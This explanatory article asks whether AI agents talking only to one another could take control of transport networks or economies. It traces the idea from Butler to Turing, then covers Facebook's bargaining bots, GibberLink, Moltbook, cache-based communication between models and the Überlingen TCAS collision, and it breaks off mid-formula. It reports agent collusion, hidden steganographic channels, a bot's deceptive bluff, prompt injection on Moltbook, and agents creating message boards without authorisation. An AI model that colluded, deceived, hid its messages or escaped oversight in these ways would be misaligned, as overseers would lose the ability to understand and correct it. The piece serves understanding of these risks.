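# AI systems that communicate only with one another and take control of transport networks and national economies: plausibility and risks

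## The idea, its origin and what it would require

The simplest version of this speculation is that machines will one day communicate mainly with one another and, through those exchanges, come to run transport networks and national economies. A stronger version adds that people could then neither understand what the machines were doing nor take the work back. Parts of the idea are older than the electronic computer.

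### Butler, Turing, Asimov and Warwick

In June 1863 the writer Samuel Butler sent a letter to *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, suggesting that machines were a kind of mechanical life, that they were evolving, and that they might eventually supplant people. He developed the idea in three chapters of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator visits a country that destroyed most of its machinery long ago and finds the book that explains why. The book's author notes that when one engine whistles and another gets out of its way, a driver still has to hear the whistle, and wonders whether engines will one day be able to do this without a driver's ears.

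Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had laid much of the theoretical groundwork for computing, linked conversation between machines to machines taking control in a talk titled *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He gave it to The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester in which a panel debated a guest's talk. Near the end, Turing supposed that thinking machines were possible and asked what would follow. He thought they would soon outstrip human abilities, since they would not die and could "converse with each other to sharpen their wits". He concluded that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, citing *Erewhon*. In this argument, machines improve by talking to one another, and they take control because they have become more capable. Turing did not discuss what they would control or how they would gain the authority to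 do it.

A year earlier, "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), had supplied some of that detail. It imagines an Earth divided into four regions, each with a giant calculating Machine that manages its economy. Officials feed the Machines data and act on the answers. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, has noticed small faults: 20,000 long tons too much steel, a Mexican canal two months behind schedule, layoffs at a food plant in Tientsin. No engineer can check the Machines for errors, because each generation helped to design the next, and this happened ten times. Byerley suspects sabotage by people who ignore the Machines' instructions, which the Machines cannot enforce.

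The robot psychologist Susan Calvin replies that they need none. When an executive departs from an instruction, the effect shows up in the economic figures used for the next calculation. Suppose a factory manager always makes 10 per cent less than the Machine recommends. If the best output is 100 tons, the Machine will recommend 111, and the manager will make 100. Calvin also argues that the faults are deliberate. The Machines' first rule is to protect humanity, and in her view economic disruption harms humanity most. The most likely cause of disruption is the destruction of the Machines, so they are easing their opponents out of positions of influence. Calvin admits that this is a guess. Asked about the steel, the Machine had answered only, "The matter admits of no explanation." Asimov's Machines never hold a conversation in the story, but each one uses the results of the other three as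 data.

Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, presented the idea as a forecast. In *March of the Machines* (1997), he argued that machines would overtake human intelligence and then dominate people. In *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997), an article published the day after the book, he mentioned an economic takeover in passing, writing that intelligent networks with no physical reach "would be limited to taking over our banking", running the Stock Exchange and arranging trade. He found networks with weapons far more alarming. He answered the objection that people can always switch a machine off by saying that nobody could switch off the Internet, because it was too big and people were too dependent on it.

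The evidence behind the forecast was modest. The publisher's description of the 2004 paperback of *March of the Machines* credits Warwick with robots that "communicate in their own language". *In the Mind of the Machine*, Andrew's (1999) review of a revised edition, describes these robots, the "Seven Dwarfs", as small mobile devices that avoided obstacles, looked for a charging station and, in later versions, exchanged simple signals. Andrew's main objection to the contest Warwick imagined is that a breakaway faction of machines would face people who have loyal machines of their own, which makes a takeover look less likely. This assumes that the loyal machines stay loyal, which depends partly on what they and the breakaway machines communicate to each other.

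### Agents and the messages between them

Today the speculation is about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or buying things. A chatbot that compares train fares, buys the ticket and rebooks after a cancellation is an agent, while one that only recommends a train is barely one. The line is blurred, and *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes that the language model directs its own process and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat agency as a matter of degree along five dimensions: acting on an environment, learning, working without guidance, pursuing goals, and keeping memory and intent consistent over time. A computer that steers an aircraft away from a collision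 would score high on some of these and close to zero on others.

A multi-agent system is a set of agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to work together. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the person or organisation an agent acts for its principal. One principal may run many agents, as the operator of an automated warehouse does. Agents with different principals may also meet, as self-driving cars from rival companies do on the same road. Large groups of software agents are cheap because a developer that has paid to train a model can then run millions of copies of it.

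Talk of machines "communicating only with each other" runs together three properties that can occur separately:

- Exclusive communication is an exchange between machines in which no human takes part. Two companies' ordering systems may settle a delivery this way in plain English, with a full record that anyone in either office can open.
- Illegible communication is an exchange that a human overseer cannot read and understand in time to act on it. The messages may be strings of numbers. They may also be ordinary sentences that arrive by the million, or that take effect within a thousandth of a second.
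- Secret communication is an exchange that the machines conceal from their overseers. It can look perfectly legible. In steganography, the practice of hiding one message inside another, a dull paragraph about the weather can carry an instruction to whoever knows the code.

Communication between AI systems can be exclusive, illegible or secret. Most traffic between computers is exclusive, and this causes little concern. Illegibility prevents the overseer from objecting in time. Secrecy is the most serious, because it implies that something in the system works against the overseer. The message boards that OpenAI's agents set up without authorisation in 2026 raise questions about all three.

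### Control and advice

Control is the power to decide what a system does, while advice only informs whoever holds that power. A navigation app gives advice, since it proposes a route and the driver turns the wheel. But if nearly every driver in a city accepts nearly every route it proposes, the app determines where the traffic goes, even though no one has given it authority over any car. Asimov's Machines control a whole planet in the same way, through advice that people follow.

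*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents' autonomy by the role left to the user. A collaborator can change the agent's work or take it over at any point. An approver is consulted only when the agent fails, reaches a risky step or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The paper warns that approvers may stop paying attention and approve everything. An approver who does this has formal control but no longer exercises it.

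Lassiter and Bent cite work by Shome and colleagues in which some users of AI agents misunderstood when a human needed to step in. Human oversight is people's ability to see what a system is doing, understand it, and stop or correct it in time, so it depends on the overseers as well as the system.

### Five conditions

For machines to take over a transport network or an economy in the way the speculation describes, five conditions would have to hold together.

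1. A channel between the machines. Without one there are only separate machines, and people can deal with each of them alone.
2. A common aim. Machines that exchange messages but want different outcomes may obstruct one another as readily as they combine.
3. The competence to run the system. Machines that took charge of a railway and could not schedule the trains would produce a breakdown, and people would have to step back in.
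4. Authority over it. A timetable or a price changes nothing until it takes effect, so the machines' decisions must bind, whether by law, by wiring or by habit.
5. Humans unable to take it back. As long as people can stop the machines and carry on without them, they have only lent the system out.

The lifts in a large office block meet four of the five requirements. Their controllers exchange signals about where people are waiting, share the aim of keeping waits short, do the job well, and move the cars without human approval. They don't meet the fifth, because a caretaker with a key can take a lift out of automatic service and everybody else can use the stairs. Asimov's Machines meet all five if Calvin has guessed right.

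Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can act in coordinated ways without exchanging messages, because a common cause, such as shared training, has already shaped their decisions. Agents can also have a common aim without plotting together, for example when a company gives the same instruction to a thousand copies of one agent.

The last condition comes closest to what AI policy calls loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes this as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The same paper quotes a stricter definition from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by experts from many countries, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". Neither definition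 requires the machines to resist. People may be unable to take a system back because stopping it would be too disruptive, which was Warwick's point about the Internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar but milder point, that problems are hard to fix after deployment because repairs disrupt operations.

### Three routes

Machines could come to meet the five conditions by seizure, by delegation or by accident.

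In a seizure, machines take authority that nobody gave them. Most films show this version, and people usually read Turing's phrase about machines taking control this way. A seizure requires misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Either many machines must be misaligned at once, or one misaligned machine must be able to get the others to join it.

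AI systems could gain control without rebelling if people hand over decisions one at a time, each time for a sensible reason, until the decisions they still make no longer matter much. Hammond and colleagues identify a competitive pressure to delegate, since agents that act and adapt on their own have an advantage over systems that wait for a human. The "production web" is a modern scenario of this kind, in which automated companies trade increasingly with one another. Asimov's plot also begins with delegation, and one regional official cheerfully calls his own post a sinecure. It ends closer to seizure, with the Machines protecting their position against the people who might remove them.

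An accident is a loss of control that neither people nor machines were aiming for. Andrew thought Warwick was premature in expecting a deliberate, orchestrated takeover, but took accidents more seriously and described two kinds. In the first, people may play down machines' harmful side effects because the short-term benefits are so attractive, as with the motor car. In the second, people may come to depend on machines that seem reliable and then run into a hidden fault, such as the millennium bug, which Andrew had in mind when writing in 1999. With a fault of this kind, the "common aim" may be only the same mistake in every copy, and the loss of control may last only until someone repairs the fault.

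An off switch is a reasonable defence against AI systems that seize control, if people can reach it in time. It is much less useful when people have handed control to the systems, because those who could press it have strong reasons not to.

### How groups of agents fail

Testing agents one at a time will miss some of these dangers. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes hazards that don't arise when an agent works alone, such as one agent's error spreading through all the agents connected to it. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

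Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same objective. Hammond and colleagues demonstrated it with two copies of GPT-3.5, a language model that was already old in 2025. They trained one on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. With this training, the models failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 without it. Each rule works when all drivers follow it, but the models blocked the road because they followed different ones. Agents that can talk to one another should mostly avoid this problem, so the experiment is most relevant to situations that leave no time to talk.

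Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" broadly, to cover cases where agents whose objectives differ but overlap end up with an outcome that could be better for some of them without being worse for the rest. For example, a personal assistant might book a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, which helps the user but leaves fewer tables for everyone else. Roads could be misused in the same way if profit-seeking companies sent out agents that each claimed as much space as they could.

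Agents collude when they cooperate for their own benefit in ways that harm others or break the rules they were given. Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they adapt to each other's behaviour without communicating. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will apply to AI systems, which can communicate in ways very unlike human speech, and they note that it may be hard to attribute intent to a simple trading program. If they are right, an overseer who reads every message could still miss the collusion.

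Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems become more capable. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent is better at pursuing an objective that sets it against others. Of the three failures, collusion is closest to the old speculation, and it is hard to define in practice. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion in simulated markets, lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation as an open problem. For example, if the agents of two delivery fleets agree to keep off each other's streets at rush hour, they may be relieving congestion or dividing up customers, and their messages could be the same in both cases.

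## Machines talking to machines by design: Facebook's bots, GibberLink and Moltbook

Overseers can search agents' messages for collusion only if the messages are legible. Facebook's bots, GibberLink and Moltbook became famous because people thought the machines had invented a private language, or were about to. People set up all three on purpose, unlike the message boards that OpenAI's agents created without authorisation in 2026. The three systems help answer the narrower question of whether machines left to talk to one another drift away from human language, and why they would.

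### A signalling game

A small game illustrates the basic reason to expect drift. Four railway tracks lead into a station, and exactly one is free. The sender sees which track is free and sends one of four signals. The receiver can't see the tracks and sets the points after getting the signal. Both players score 1 if the train ends up on the free track and 0 otherwise.

The sender follows a rule *s* that assigns a signal to each track, and the receiver follows a rule *r* that assigns a track to each signal. If each track is equally likely to be free, the players' average score is the share of tracks *t* for which *r*(*s*(*t*)) = *t*. To succeed every time, the sender needs a different signal for each track, because if two tracks shared a signal, the receiver would choose the same track for both and be wrong for one. The receiver's rule must also undo the sender's. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1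 = 24 ways to give four tracks four different signals, and exactly one receiver's rule undoes each of them, so 24 codes earn the perfect score of 1.

Suppose the signals are now the words "one", "two", "three" and "four". English is the code in which "one" means track one, and so on. In each of the other 23 codes, at least two words have the wrong meaning, but the trains arrive just as reliably. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there would be about 994 billion perfect codes (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997), and the players would still score no higher by using the English one.

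When machines learn the game by trial and error, chance determines which code they settle on. At first they signal and respond at random, and succeed a quarter of the time. Each success makes that signal and that response a little more likely, so an accidental link between "three" and track one can become a convention.

A designer can break the tie by adding even a tiny bonus for using words in their English sense, which makes the English code the single best one. A receiver that already understands English and never changes also breaks the tie, because only one of the sender's 256 possible rules, the English one, then succeeds every time. A penalty for each word can have the opposite effect. Suppose the sender loses 0.01 points per word and would normally say "track three is free". That message scores 0.96 points, while a single agreed word, even an unrelated one such as "hat", scores 0.99.

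### Facebook's negotiating bots

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech taught chatbots to bargain. Two players saw the same five to seven objects (books, hats and balls) and were asked to agree on how to divide them. Each player had a private list of what the objects were worth, adding up to 10 points. If they failed to agree, or reported different versions of the deal, both got nothing, so they needed to understand each other even though they were competing.

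The bots first learned from 5,808 of these negotiations, held between workers hired online. A neural network learned to predict what a person would write next. It wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and the behaviour that earns a reward becomes more frequent. The bots practised on each other, and the reward was the value of the objects they won.

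This reward did not depend on the bots using English. According to Facebook's account of the work, training spread the final reward back over every word the bot had produced. If a bot won a good deal while repeating itself, the repetition became more likely along with the useful words. When both bots were learning, each could also adapt to the other's odd phrasing. Lewis and colleagues found that updating both "led to divergence from human language".

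One line in The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) begins "balls have zero to me" and repeats the last two words eight times. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translates another of the bots' phrases, "i i can i i i everything else", roughly as an offer to take three items and leave the rest, and says that the bots found this shorthand because it was efficient. Efficiency may not be needed to explain the bots' language. The researchers did not penalise them for using more words, and a phrase repeated eight times is hardly brief. The lack of any reward for using English is enough of an explanation. According to WTOP's *No, Facebook did not shut down AI program for getting too smart* (2017), Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told a reporter at the time that the team had not included a reward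 for speaking as a normal person would.

To fix the problem, the researchers trained one bot while keeping its partner frozen as the version that imitated people. After every four updates based on reward, they gave the learner one update based on the human dialogues. The resulting bots could bargain with people online, few of whom seemed to notice they were dealing with a machine.

The bots still deceived when they were kept to English. In one negotiation, two hats were worth 5 points each to one bot, and the other items were worth nothing to it. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as if that were a concession, and left with both hats and the full 10 points. Lewis and colleagues had not programmed this tactic. A person reading the exchange would have understood every word but would have needed the bot's private list of values to detect the bluff.

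The story of a panicked shutdown came later. The fact-checking site BOOM traced it back through an article in *Co.Design*, which reported that Facebook had decided to make the bots use plain English. Other outlets presented this change as an emergency. The Independent's *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down* (2017) said that Facebook had abandoned the experiment after the programs began chatting in a language only they understood. *The Sun* asked whether machines were taking over. When BOOM asked the *Co.Design* writer, he agreed that Facebook had reprogrammed the bots, not shut them down. Lewis had explained the change by saying, "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people."

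The drift was real, though, and other researchers have seen it too. Kahn mentions work at OpenAI by Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel, also from 2017, in which agents that trained together on shared tasks developed their own language. Facebook's bots were competing with each other, which shows that machines can also develop a private code without a common aim.

### GibberLink

GibberLink uses a machine code that people chose in advance. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built it in February 2025 at a London hackathon held by ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. In their demonstration, one voice agent calls another to book a hotel room. The agents start in English and switch to rapid electronic chirps once they have established that both are AI systems.

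The agents switch to chirping because Starkov and Pidkuiko programmed them to. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, explains that they gave each agent a function and told it to call the function once it had realised that the other party was an AI and the other party had confirmed the switch. The function ends the ordinary voice call and starts the chirping. If a person answers the phone, the agent keeps speaking English.

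GibberLink saves time and computing power by leaving out speech. A voice agent normally composes a sentence as text and converts it to audio, which the other agent has to convert back into text and can mishear a name or a date. GibberLink instead encodes the text directly as sound, using a free program called ggwave. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* describes pure data as "faster, more precise, and error-proof", though data played through a loudspeaker is unlikely to be error-proof. The method has the advantage of working over ordinary phone lines, speakers and microphones, but two agents connected over the internet would have no reason to use sound.

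The code for both GibberLink and ggwave is public, and anyone can play the demonstration video to a ggwave decoder and read the messages, although ElevenLabs' showcase page, *Gibberlink*, calls the project "AI's secret language". In the terms of the railway game, the two agents use one of the many perfect codes, and the codebook is on the Internet. A hotel manager who picked up the extension could follow the call only if someone had attached a decoder to the line, and without one could not object to a booking before the agents had made it.

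### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026 as a forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. Its slogan, quoted in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), included the words "Humans welcome to observe". The agents typically ran on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model use tools and act on its owner's computer. Within days, screenshots circulated in which agents seemed to call for encrypted channels or a secret language. Elon Musk described the site as "the very early stages of the singularity".

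Moltbook's size depends on what one counts. By the time Meta bought it, the site claimed about 2.8 million registered agents, 2 million posts and 13 million comments, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*. Registrations are a poor measure, because one person could create any number of agents. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites the security firm Wiz, which found about 17,000 human accounts behind an earlier total of 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents per account. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), in a version revised in October, counts over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from roughly 185,000 active agents.

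*The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from Moltbook's first twelve days. It puts the typical post at about the reading level of a fifteen- or sixteen-year-old, so almost anyone could have read it. Two-thirds of the posts were neutral in tone, and anger was the main emotion in 63 posts. Half of the posts that drew a comment got their first one within about 34 seconds, but the agents rarely held a conversation. The great majority of comments answered the original post rather than another comment. Li found that only about 1 per cent of the links between agents ran both ways, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in human social networks.

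The agents had no reason to stop using English, because Moltbook had nothing like the score in the railway game. Kahn points out that they ran on models that had already been trained and did not learn from what they read or posted. Votes for a post did not change the model that wrote it. An agent could copy a phrase it had just read, since other agents' posts were part of its input, but no training process built such phrases into a code.

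Kahn thinks the agents wrote about secret languages because they were imitating their training data. Language models learn from a great deal of science fiction, and from forums where people often suggest moving to private messages. They have probably also learned from news coverage of Facebook's bots. Batra, who had watched the panic over Facebook's bots from the inside, called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo".

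Humans were behind some of the apparent conversation between agents on Moltbook. A researcher traced three of the most popular screenshots about private communication between agents. Two led back to people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. For several days, a badly configured database also let anyone post as any agent.

Li tried to measure how much of the activity people were directing. OpenClaw agents wake up on a regular schedule, typically every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while prompts from a person make the intervals less regular. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average, so a higher score means less regular posting. Li classed the roughly 15 per cent of agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous,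 the 55 per cent that scored above 1 as under human influence, and the rest as unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena, such as a mock religion about crustaceans and the manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous agent. The evidence on the talk of secret languages was mixed.

These percentages are rough, because an agent on a laptop that its owner closes every night will post unevenly even if nobody is steering it, and a person can write one set of instructions and leave the agent to follow them on a regular schedule. Li's main check on the method is a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new login details. Accounts with uneven timing came back first, as expected if attentive owners were running them. Yet Li also reports a surge of evenly timed accounts in the days after the restart, and says they resumed before the human operators returned.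 The two explanations conflict. Separately, Brach and colleagues cite a finding that activity peaked during American and European business hours, which does point towards a large human role. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop, which was true of the site's rules but not of how people used it.

The main danger on Moltbook came from posts in plain text. An agent may treat instructions in a post as commands, which is known as prompt injection. One analysis found hidden instructions of this kind in 2.6 per cent of posts, and a separate study, cited in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), found language urging some action in 18.4 per cent. Brach and colleagues found agents publishing passwords and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets on pages that anyone could search. A message between agents can therefore do harm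 even if it is not in code, as long as the agent that receives it can act on it before its owner reads it.

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, and Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined its AI laboratory. Kahn ends by warning about a different kind of agent, one that keeps learning by reinforcement while it works with others. Such agents would be in the same position as Facebook's bots, but they would be far more capable and have real tasks to do.

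### Sending numbers instead of words

Researchers are also working on ways for language models to communicate without language. A language model calculates with long lists of numbers and turns the result into text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. When one model sends text to another, the second has to turn the words back into numbers. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys methods for sending the numbers directly. Liu notes that converting to text and back takes time, and that the text can leave out the sender's uncertainty and the alternatives it considered.

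A method from 2024 called CIPHER makes the loss easy to see. Suppose a model is working out when a delivery will arrive, and gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.6 and "Thursday" 0.4. In text it would probably just write "Tuesday". Inside the model, each word corresponds to a list of numbers called an embedding. With CIPHER, the sender passes on the average of the embeddings, weighted by probability:

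message = 0.6 × *e*(Tuesday) + 0.4 × *e*(Thursday)

The receiver gets both days and their weights in one message. A person who opened the log would find a list of numbers that doesn't match any word.

Newer methods send much more. As a model reads, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each piece of text at each of its layers. This store, the KV cache, works as the model's short-term memory, and the model consults it whenever it produces the next word. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) describes a small network that translates one model's cache into a form another model can use and merges the two caches. Pairs of models connected this way were 6.4 to 14.2 per cent more accurate on average than single models. They were also about 3 to 5 per cent more accurate than pairs that exchanged text, and 2.5 times as fast.

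That translator was large, and it required both models to have the same text, which agents with different jobs seldom do. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, shrank it from 956 megabytes to 13 and trained it to send a summary of the information the receiver lacked. In early experiments with models given different texts, the method was 8.5 times as fast as communicating in text and produced 23 per cent more answers that exactly matched the correct one.

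*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of the same model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a learned conversion between their caches. Copying a model is also the cheapest way to get a large group of agents, so the groups that are easiest to assemble could also most easily stop using words to communicate.

*Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (August 2026) reports that multi-agent systems in use outside the laboratory coordinate only through natural language. But the incentive to abandon it is stronger here than it was for Facebook's bots. Those bots drifted from English because they weren't rewarded for using it, whereas a company that replaces text with caches could get faster and somewhat better answers. Using text would carry a penalty, like the word charge in the railway game, that the company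 would want to avoid.

Replacing text with caches would make oversight much harder. An overseer can search a text log for a customer's name, quote it in court or give it to someone who has never seen the system. A log of caches is a complete record of what one model sent to another, but a person would need another tool to interpret it and would have to trust that tool. An overseer could still see from the receiving model's actions that a delivery had gone to the wrong city, but might not be able to find out which agent had caused the mistake or why.

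Liu's list of open problems includes hybrid systems, in which agents send text along with the numbers. People could read the text, but only training or testing could establish that it matched what the numbers conveyed. The same doubt already applies to the reasoning that single models write out as they work. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) finds in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this reasoning is a less complete guide to the models' behaviour than it used to be.

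## Aircraft that settle collisions between themselves: TCAS and the Überlingen crash

Since the early 1990s, airliners have been exchanging messages that no human reads. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that communicates by radio with its counterparts on other aircraft. When two aircraft are about to collide, their computers settle which will climb and which will descend, and each tells its own pilots what to do. If an air traffic controller gives a conflicting instruction, the rules say the pilots should follow TCAS.

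TCAS is a fixed set of rules that engineers wrote. It doesn't learn, and it can't acquire an aim its designers didn't give it. We can therefore use it to study, separately from misalignment, what happens when people give final authority to machines that communicate only with each other.

### How two aircraft agree

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers signals from ground radar with the aircraft's identity and altitude. TCAS sends similar signals from the air. According to a 2011 booklet from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, TCAS uses the replies to track the distance, altitude and direction of nearby aircraft, and sends a signal every second to any aircraft that comes close. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is missing or switched off.

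TCAS then estimates how long the two aircraft have before they are closest to each other. With the distance in nautical miles and the closing speed in knots, the sum is:

seconds left = distance ÷ closing speed × 3,600

Two aircraft that are 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 32 seconds (8 ÷ 900 × 3,600). TCAS does a similar calculation for altitude, so that it does not raise an alarm when one aircraft will pass far above the other. Aircraft that are closing very slowly could drift dangerously close while the estimated time was still long, so TCAS also uses a fixed distance in these cases.

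The first alarm is a traffic advisory, a voice announcing "traffic, traffic". It tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft, but they must not change course because of it. The second is a resolution advisory, which orders a manoeuvre such as a climb. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the FAA gives the thresholds as 48 seconds for the first and 35 for the second. The two aircraft in the example would have reached those thresholds at 12 and 8.75 nautical miles, so at 8 miles their pilots would have received their orders three seconds earlier. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, where traffic is denser and long warning times would produce too many needless alarms. Below about 1,000 feet, TCAS issues no resolution advisories.

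To choose an order, TCAS projects two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending, and compares the vertical gap each would leave. It avoids sending its aircraft through the other's altitude where it can. It then picks the mildest order that leaves a large enough gap, and at most cruising altitudes the required gap is 600 feet. TCAS assumes that the pilots take five seconds to react and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

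The two computers must not choose the same direction. Usually one identifies the threat slightly earlier, chooses a direction, for example "climb", and sends a message every second that restricts the other to descending. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft whose transponder has the higher identification number switches. The number is unrelated to safety and is used only to break the tie. A shared rule about pulling over to the left or the right would have done the same for the two language models that blocked an ambulance.

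Suppose the two aircraft in the example start at the same altitude and their pilots get their orders with 32 seconds left. After five seconds to react, they have 27 seconds to climb or descend. At 25 feet per second, each aircraft moves slightly less than 675 feet, because it takes a moment to build up speed. If both crews obey, the aircraft pass about 1,300 feet apart. If one crew ignores its order and flies level, the gap is still about 650 feet. But if that crew does the opposite of its order, both aircraft move the same way and there may be no gap.

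### The collision of 1 July 2002

That happened over Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance. A Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet on a dark, clear night, and their paths crossed at right angles. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minutes in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

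Controllers in Zurich were responsible for that airspace, but only one was working because his colleague had gone to rest, a habit managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled his main telephone lines and the conflict warnings on his screen. He spent much of the last five minutes before the collision handling a delayed Airbus, trying to call its destination airport on a faulty backup telephone. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning about the Tupolev and the Boeing just over two minutes before they collided, but could not get through to Zurich.

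Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS announced "traffic, traffic" in both cockpits. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller noticed the danger and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. The instructor in command ordered the descent before the controller had finished speaking.

Both TCAS computers issued their orders when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at roughly 710 knots, which by the formula above left 36 seconds. The Boeing's order was "descend, descend". The Tupolev's was "climb, climb", and it came just as the pilot was pushing the nose down.

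The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls because the copilot had gone to the lavatory. He switched off the autopilot within about two seconds and began to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot who had no duties on that flight said, "It says climb." The instructor answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller had heard no reply to his first instruction, so he repeated it, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledged it. He also told them that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was to their left. He then saw the Tupolev descending, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus.

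TCAS ordered the Boeing to descend faster and later ordered the Tupolev to climb faster. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot repeated that the order was to climb, but the aircraft kept descending. Thirteen seconds before the collision, the Boeing's crew reported a "TCAS descent" by radio. The controller missed it, partly because the Airbus's crew was calling him on another frequency. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people on board died: 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev, and the Boeing's two pilots.

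### Two authorities at once

Neither TCAS computer had malfunctioned. In simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, the first two TCAS orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction came too late to maintain the required separation, but on its own it would probably have prevented the collision too. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed level. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

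The computers exchanged correct messages, but their channel was private, which made this harder to notice. The controller did not know that TCAS had ordered the Boeing to descend and could learn it only from the pilots. They took 23 seconds to report it, because the captain was flying alone and the frequency was busy. The Tupolev's crew heard their own order but not the Boeing's. To infer that the other aircraft was probably descending, they had to know that TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite orders, and the BFU thought the instructor might not have known this.

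The written rules did not make clear whether crews should follow TCAS or air traffic control when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operations manual called air traffic control the main means of avoiding collisions, but it also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS order. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a "backup" to air traffic control, and international rules left the choice to the pilot. The BFU counted these contradictions among the causes of the accident, along with the staffing in Zurich. It assumed that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. He had begun speaking seven seconds before TCAS issued its order.

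Three months after the collision, the investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of what a controller tells them. The FAA's booklet sets out such a rule. A controller who knows that an aircraft is responding to TCAS must not contradict its order, and is not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others until the manoeuvre is over. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written for pilots, the UN's aviation body now also puts TCAS first. Pilots may still refuse an order if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they can clearly see the other aircraft and are sure of missing it. Warnings about wind shear and flying into the ground take priority over TCAS.

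The software changed more slowly. The version on both aircraft could reverse an order if a pilot went the wrong way, but only once the aircraft had swapped places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same altitude, so they never met that condition. Engineers had developed a correction before the accident. When Eurocontrol simulated the encounter with this correction, TCAS reversed its orders, and the aircraft would have missed each other if the Boeing's crew had complied. The revised standard, version 7.1, won approval only in June 2008, and the FAA expected the first units to be in use in 2010 or 2011.

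Version 7.1 also replaced the ambiguous order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off". According to the guidance page *TCAS II version 7.1*, many pilots had responded to the old order by climbing or descending faster, when the correct response was always to reduce their vertical speed.

### ACAS X

The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, replaces many of the hand-written rules with a table that a computer works out in advance. The designers supply a model of how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave, and put a cost on each bad outcome, with a very high cost for a collision and a much lower one for a needless alarm. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backwards, finding the action with the lowest expected cost for each combination of altitudes, speeds and time remaining. In symbols, the cost of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

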